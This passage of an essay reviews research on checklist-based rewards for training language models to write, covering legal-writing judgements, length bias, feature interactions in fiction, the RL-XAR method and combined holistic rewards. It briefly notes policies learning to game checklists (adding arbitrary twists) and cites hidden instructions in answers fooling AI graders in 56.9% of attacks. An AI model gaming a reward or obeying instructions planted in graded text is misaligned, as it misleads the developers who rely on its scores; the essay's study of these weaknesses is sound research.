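| Single judgements that match the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

For the first row, the researchers pooled all the judgements on each task, ranked the three levels and calculated the correlation with the intended ranking, then averaged the correlations over the 30 tasks. Pooling turns a modest advantage into a large one. If each of the roughly 17 comparisons for a pair of levels is independently right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. The second row is a better guide for training, where a verifier often judges each draft only once. The gap in that row is much smaller, although 54.2% is barely better than guessing.

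When Yang and colleagues compared responses from two different quality levels on the same checklist item, the scores were equal about three quarters of the time. When they compared an excellent response with a good one, the excellent response scored higher in 13.3% of comparisons and lower in 11.1%. In the five checklists they examined closely, most items concerned one of the six qualities they had varied, usually completeness.

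With an AI judge, adding up the points also hid information that the items contained. GPT-5.4 gave intermediate, good and excellent responses an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for their merits but deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for their faults, so the totals were almost identical, at 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, the share of tasks on which excellent responses outscored intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83%. Removing deductions made little difference with the lawyers' scores.

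The comparisons also have a serious weakness, which is that the better responses were nearly always longer. A judge who always chose the longer response would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. To test the effect of length, the researchers had Claude rewrite the weaker response to be the longer of the two, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs again. They preferred the excellent response 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. If length helped the excellent response in the original pairs as much as it hurt it in the rewritten ones, the lawyers would choose it about 57% of the time if both responses were the same length.

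That is close to the checklists' 54.2%, though the two figures come from different sets of judgements. Longer responses may also contain more useful analysis, so a preference for length isn't always a bias. The study shows that scoring with these checklists largely failed to detect the intended differences, but it is much weaker evidence that comparing responses identified good legal work. The same caution applies to the study's eight AI judges, which all matched the intended order more often when they compared responses than when they used the checklists. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, matched it 89.0% of the time by comparing and 46.5% with the checklists.

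### When one part changes the value of another

The request for a story about a struggling young couple, with an ending in the style of O. Henry, shows what a sum can miss. Suppose the checklist has one item for a surprise ending and another for earlier details that prepare for it. A reader might rate four versions of the story as follows:

| | No surprise ending | Surprise ending |
|---|---|---|
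| **No preparation** | 5 | 3 |
| **Preparation** | 4 | 9 |

The plain story, which has neither a surprise nor preparation for one, is decent. A surprise without preparation seems arbitrary, and preparation that leads nowhere is clutter, but a story with both is excellent. The reader's rating falls by one point when preparation is added to a story without a surprise, and rises by six when it is added to a story with one. A weighted sum adds the same amount for preparation in both cases. With any positive weights, it also ranks the plain story last, although the reader ranks it second. A policy that writes plain stories would therefore get a higher reward by adding an arbitrary twist.

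Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, make this argument about fiction in general. They say that a character's psychology shapes the logic of the plot and the plot limits the tone, so no weighted sum captures these interactions. They describe the mistake as assuming that the qualities are statistically independent, which isn't quite right. A sum can be accurate even if good plots and good characters often occur together, as long as each is worth the same with or without the other.

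In their experiment, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 100 examples of expert reasoning about creative choices, then measured how sensitive its word probabilities were to literary constraints. The improvement was statistically significant on 20 paired literary tests (one-sided *p* = 0.041). This doesn't test the argument, because they did not train a model on a checklist for comparison and nobody judged any new stories.

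*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It catalogues the features of low-quality AI writing, or slop. Texts with more of these problems were more likely to be judged slop, but linear models, which add up weighted features much as a checklist does, could not fully reproduce people's judgements. Interactions between features may be one reason. However, language models acting as judges could not reproduce those judgements either, and opinions of slop are partly subjective.

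A developer can write an important relationship between features into a single checklist item, such as "An earlier scene makes the ending believable without giving it away." A story earns the reward for this item only if the scene does both. But the developer has to foresee the relationship, and even ten features form 45 pairs.

Such items are also hard to reconcile with the usual advice to keep items separate. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, want items that overlap little and that a verifier can judge independently. They acknowledge that scoring items this way may miss interactions, so they add a holistic score to the reward.

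### Merits that nobody put on the list

Suppose one draft of the council's report points out that delivery vans could use an alley behind the shops, which would remove the traders' main objection. A councillor might value this more than anything else in the report. But no checklist item covers it, and if the paragraph about the alley replaces the opening summary, the draft scores lower than drafts that keep the summary and don't mention the alley.

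Researchers in education raised this problem long before anyone trained a model on checklists. Yang and colleagues cite Sadler's 2009 article on preset criteria in grading, among other work, for the concern that such criteria miss qualities that experienced assessors recognise but find hard to list. Zou and Xu borrow the term "construct underrepresentation" from Messick's work on testing, where it means that a measure is too narrow for what it is supposed to represent. They conclude that no finite list can fully represent literary quality. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that a holistic judge will notice the alley and credit it appropriately.

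Putting creativity on the list is not enough either. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analyses scores from a Korean experiment in which three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature marked 30 argumentative essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. Students wrote six of the essays, and four AI models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, wrote the other 24. The AI essays averaged 71.8 points and the students' essays 53.4.

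Two formal criteria, correct spelling and suitable register, accounted for 44.7% of that lead. The AI essays got full marks in all 72 ratings for spelling and in 70 of 72 for register. These criteria separated the AI essays from the students' essays but hardly distinguished one AI essay from another, so criteria like these would have almost no effect on the update in GRPO. The students' essays had the highest average, or tied for it, on two criteria for creativity and one for natural phrasing.

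The readers agreed well on the totals but not on these three criteria. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of the three readers' average was 0.82 for the total, 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. A developer who checked only the agreement on totals would miss how unreliable the ratings on these criteria were. A policy trained on those ratings would partly learn the readers' individual tastes.

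The study was small, and the readers knew much about its purpose. They had helped write the criteria after learning which essays in an earlier set came from AI, and they guessed the source of each essay while scoring it. They may have given lower creativity marks to essays they suspected AI had written. The coarse scales for these criteria may also have reduced agreement. The readers gave no separate overall mark, so it is unclear whether they would have agreed more on one.

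Methods that take new items from strong drafts can add some unforeseen merits to the checklist, but only after at least one draft contains them. A developer could instead add an open item, such as "The report contains something valuable that no other item covers." This item would reward the alley immediately, but it amounts to a small holistic judgement, and the policy might learn to add an unusual suggestion to every report.

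### Fitting the items to expert writing

Li and colleagues looked for criteria that checklists miss in the work of good writers. They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. When the judges compared the two versions directly, they preferred the model's text between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on the writer and judge. When they used standard model-generated checklists for each section, the model's text scored higher every time.

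Treating these preferences as mistakes assumes that the original is better, which won't be true of every published section. But the checklists were clearly flawed. They listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so an introduction could score well by summarising the whole paper. The human authors had left material out of the introduction because it belonged elsewhere, and they lost marks for it.

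The researchers' method, called RL-XAR, changes the prompt that generates the checklists:

1. A model uses the prompt to write a checklist for each missing section, without seeing the original. A judge scores the original and the model's version against it.
2. A second model sees the current prompt, the average gap between the scores and the cases where the original lost. It rewrites the prompt to widen the gap in the original's favour. Its instructions tell it to rely on real quality and not on superficial signs of human writing, and a length limit stops it from simply adding requirements.
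3. After several rounds, the researchers keep the best prompt and train the policy on the checklists it generates.
4. They repeat the process with the trained policy's writing, to find weaknesses that remain.

An initial test used 52 sections from 13 papers, five of which the researchers held back for validation. Before the researchers revised the checklists, the original sections in the validation set averaged 3.4 points and the model's versions averaged 7.6. After seven rounds of revision, the originals averaged 5.0 and the model's versions 2.7. The revised checklists rewarded economy, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose.

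Most of the change came from lower marks for the model's text, so the checklists may have come to penalise AI writing as well as poor writing. To check this, Li and colleagues scored papers of different quality. The originals beat GPT-5.6's versions by 1.39 points when the paper was well written, 0.95 when it was average and 0.37 when it was poor. The scores therefore seem to reflect quality, but even the poorly written papers scored higher than GPT-5.6's versions. This could mean that GPT-5.6 writes worse sections than weak authors do, or that the checklists still partly reward text for sounding human.

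The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on two successive generations of checklists and kept a third generation for testing. GPT-5.6, which had not judged the training drafts, scored the results on a scale where the human originals get 10.

| Policy | First checklists | Second checklists | Third checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After the first round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
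| After the second round | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

The first round shows what a checklist can leave out. The policy overtook the human authors on the criteria it was training on, but got much worse on the second set and did not improve on the third. Training on the second set reversed that decline and also raised the score on the third to match Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the other models on that set.

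Stories and Wikipedia sections each had only one round of training, and the tests used the same kind of checklist as the training. The story score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but the Wikipedia score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. Li and colleagues suspect that the judge used in training was too weak for the Wikipedia task. As a judge, the 27-billion-parameter model preferred AI writing to human writing in both tasks, even with the revised checklists.

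The researchers also compared the trained and untrained models' writing without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 times to 1 on stories. These results are too lopsided to be luck, but they come from 38 judgements by people who had developed the method. They show that training improved the writing, but not that fitting the checklist items to expert work was the reason, because the tests didn't include a model trained on ordinary checklists. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced in September that the team had solved the AI slop problem, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim.

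### Combining a checklist with a judgement of the whole

Weng and colleagues' reward adds a holistic score to the checklist score. Let $s_r$ be the weighted checklist score, $s_c$ the share of exact requirements that a program confirms, and $s_g$ a judge's mark out of ten for the whole response, divided by ten. The reward is

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

where α sets the influence of the holistic mark. If the instruction has no requirements that a program can check, $s_c$ drops out and the denominator becomes 1 + α.

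The researchers tested each part separately. RewardBench v2 measures how well a score identifies the better responses to a prompt. The WritingBench column shows the results of training a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with each reward.

| Reward | RewardBench v2 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 50.4 |
| Holistic score only | 80.0 | 53.2 |
| Checklist only | 77.0 | 57.9 |
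| Checklist and holistic score | 84.7 | 58.4 |
| Checklist, holistic score and programs | 85.1 | 59.3 |

Combining the checklist with a holistic score was clearly better at identifying good responses than using either alone. In training, adding the holistic score to the checklist raised the WritingBench result by only 0.5 points, about as much as results varied between repeated tests. The Skywork reward model reached 58.7 without a checklist. However, WritingBench's criteria may miss the qualities that a holistic score is meant to capture.

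The schedule may also have limited the benefit, because α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps and the holistic mark has no influence by the end. Weng and colleagues reason that drafts become more alike in overall quality as the policy improves, so the checklist becomes better at finding the remaining differences. But drafts are also more likely to pass the same items late in training, and when they do, only a judgement of the whole could separate them. The researchers did not compare this schedule with a constant α.

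A modified version of GRPO suits holistic scores better. It multiplies the difference between each draft's score and the group average by a fixed number instead of dividing it by the standard deviation. Small differences between scores therefore stay small, and noise in the holistic score has less effect on the policy.

Another option is to have a judge compare two drafts using the checklist. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model this way, with another copy of the model comparing pairs of responses against written criteria. *Open Rubric System* (2026) also applies criteria to pairs. In its benchmark tests, the judge reads each pair in both orders, and a changed verdict counts as a tie. Comparing every pair in a group of 32 drafts in both orders would take 992 calls to the judge, while scoring each draft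 once would take 32. Comparing each draft with one reference text in both orders would take 64.

There is some evidence that judges work better with criteria. *RAVEL* (2026) tested a judge on responses to 200 writing instructions that 36 people with writing expertise had rated. When the task was to write a complete text, the judge picked the response with the higher human rating 92% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 72% without the checklist and to 56% without a reference text, so the reference text helped this judge more than the checklist did. For the council's report, the judge could read an earlier report that the councillors found useful, along with the five items.

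A comparison that uses criteria isn't always better than ordinary checklist grading. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, reports that the two did about equally well on US law exams. It also notes that nobody had yet tested having the judge compare answers against fixed examples and give a reason for each criterion.

### Faults that a developer can find and correct

Judgements of the whole can be wrong too. *SoK* reports that the order and length of answers bias judges who compare them, and Meta's judges, working without a checklist, usually preferred AI text to expert writing. Judges in the reward-hacking experiments also disagreed sharply about the same responses. Checklist-based graders can still be manipulated, however. *SoK* cites tests in which instructions hidden in an answer fooled them in 56.9% of attacks on average.

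The main advantage of a checklist is that a developer can see why it gave a score. Li and colleagues could read their early items and see that these rewarded miniature papers. Yang and colleagues could separate GPT-5.4's points from its deductions and see that the two cancelled out. But they had to generate new texts and collect 300 more judgements to investigate the lawyers' preference for longer responses, and they still can't say how much of that preference was bias.

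A developer can also look for what a checklist is missing by asking people to compare pairs of drafts that have the same checklist score and similar lengths, shown in random order. If people consistently prefer one kind of draft, the developer can read those pairs and look for a checklist item that would have scored the two drafts differently. If nobody can write such an item, that is a reason to give a holistic judgement some weight in the reward.
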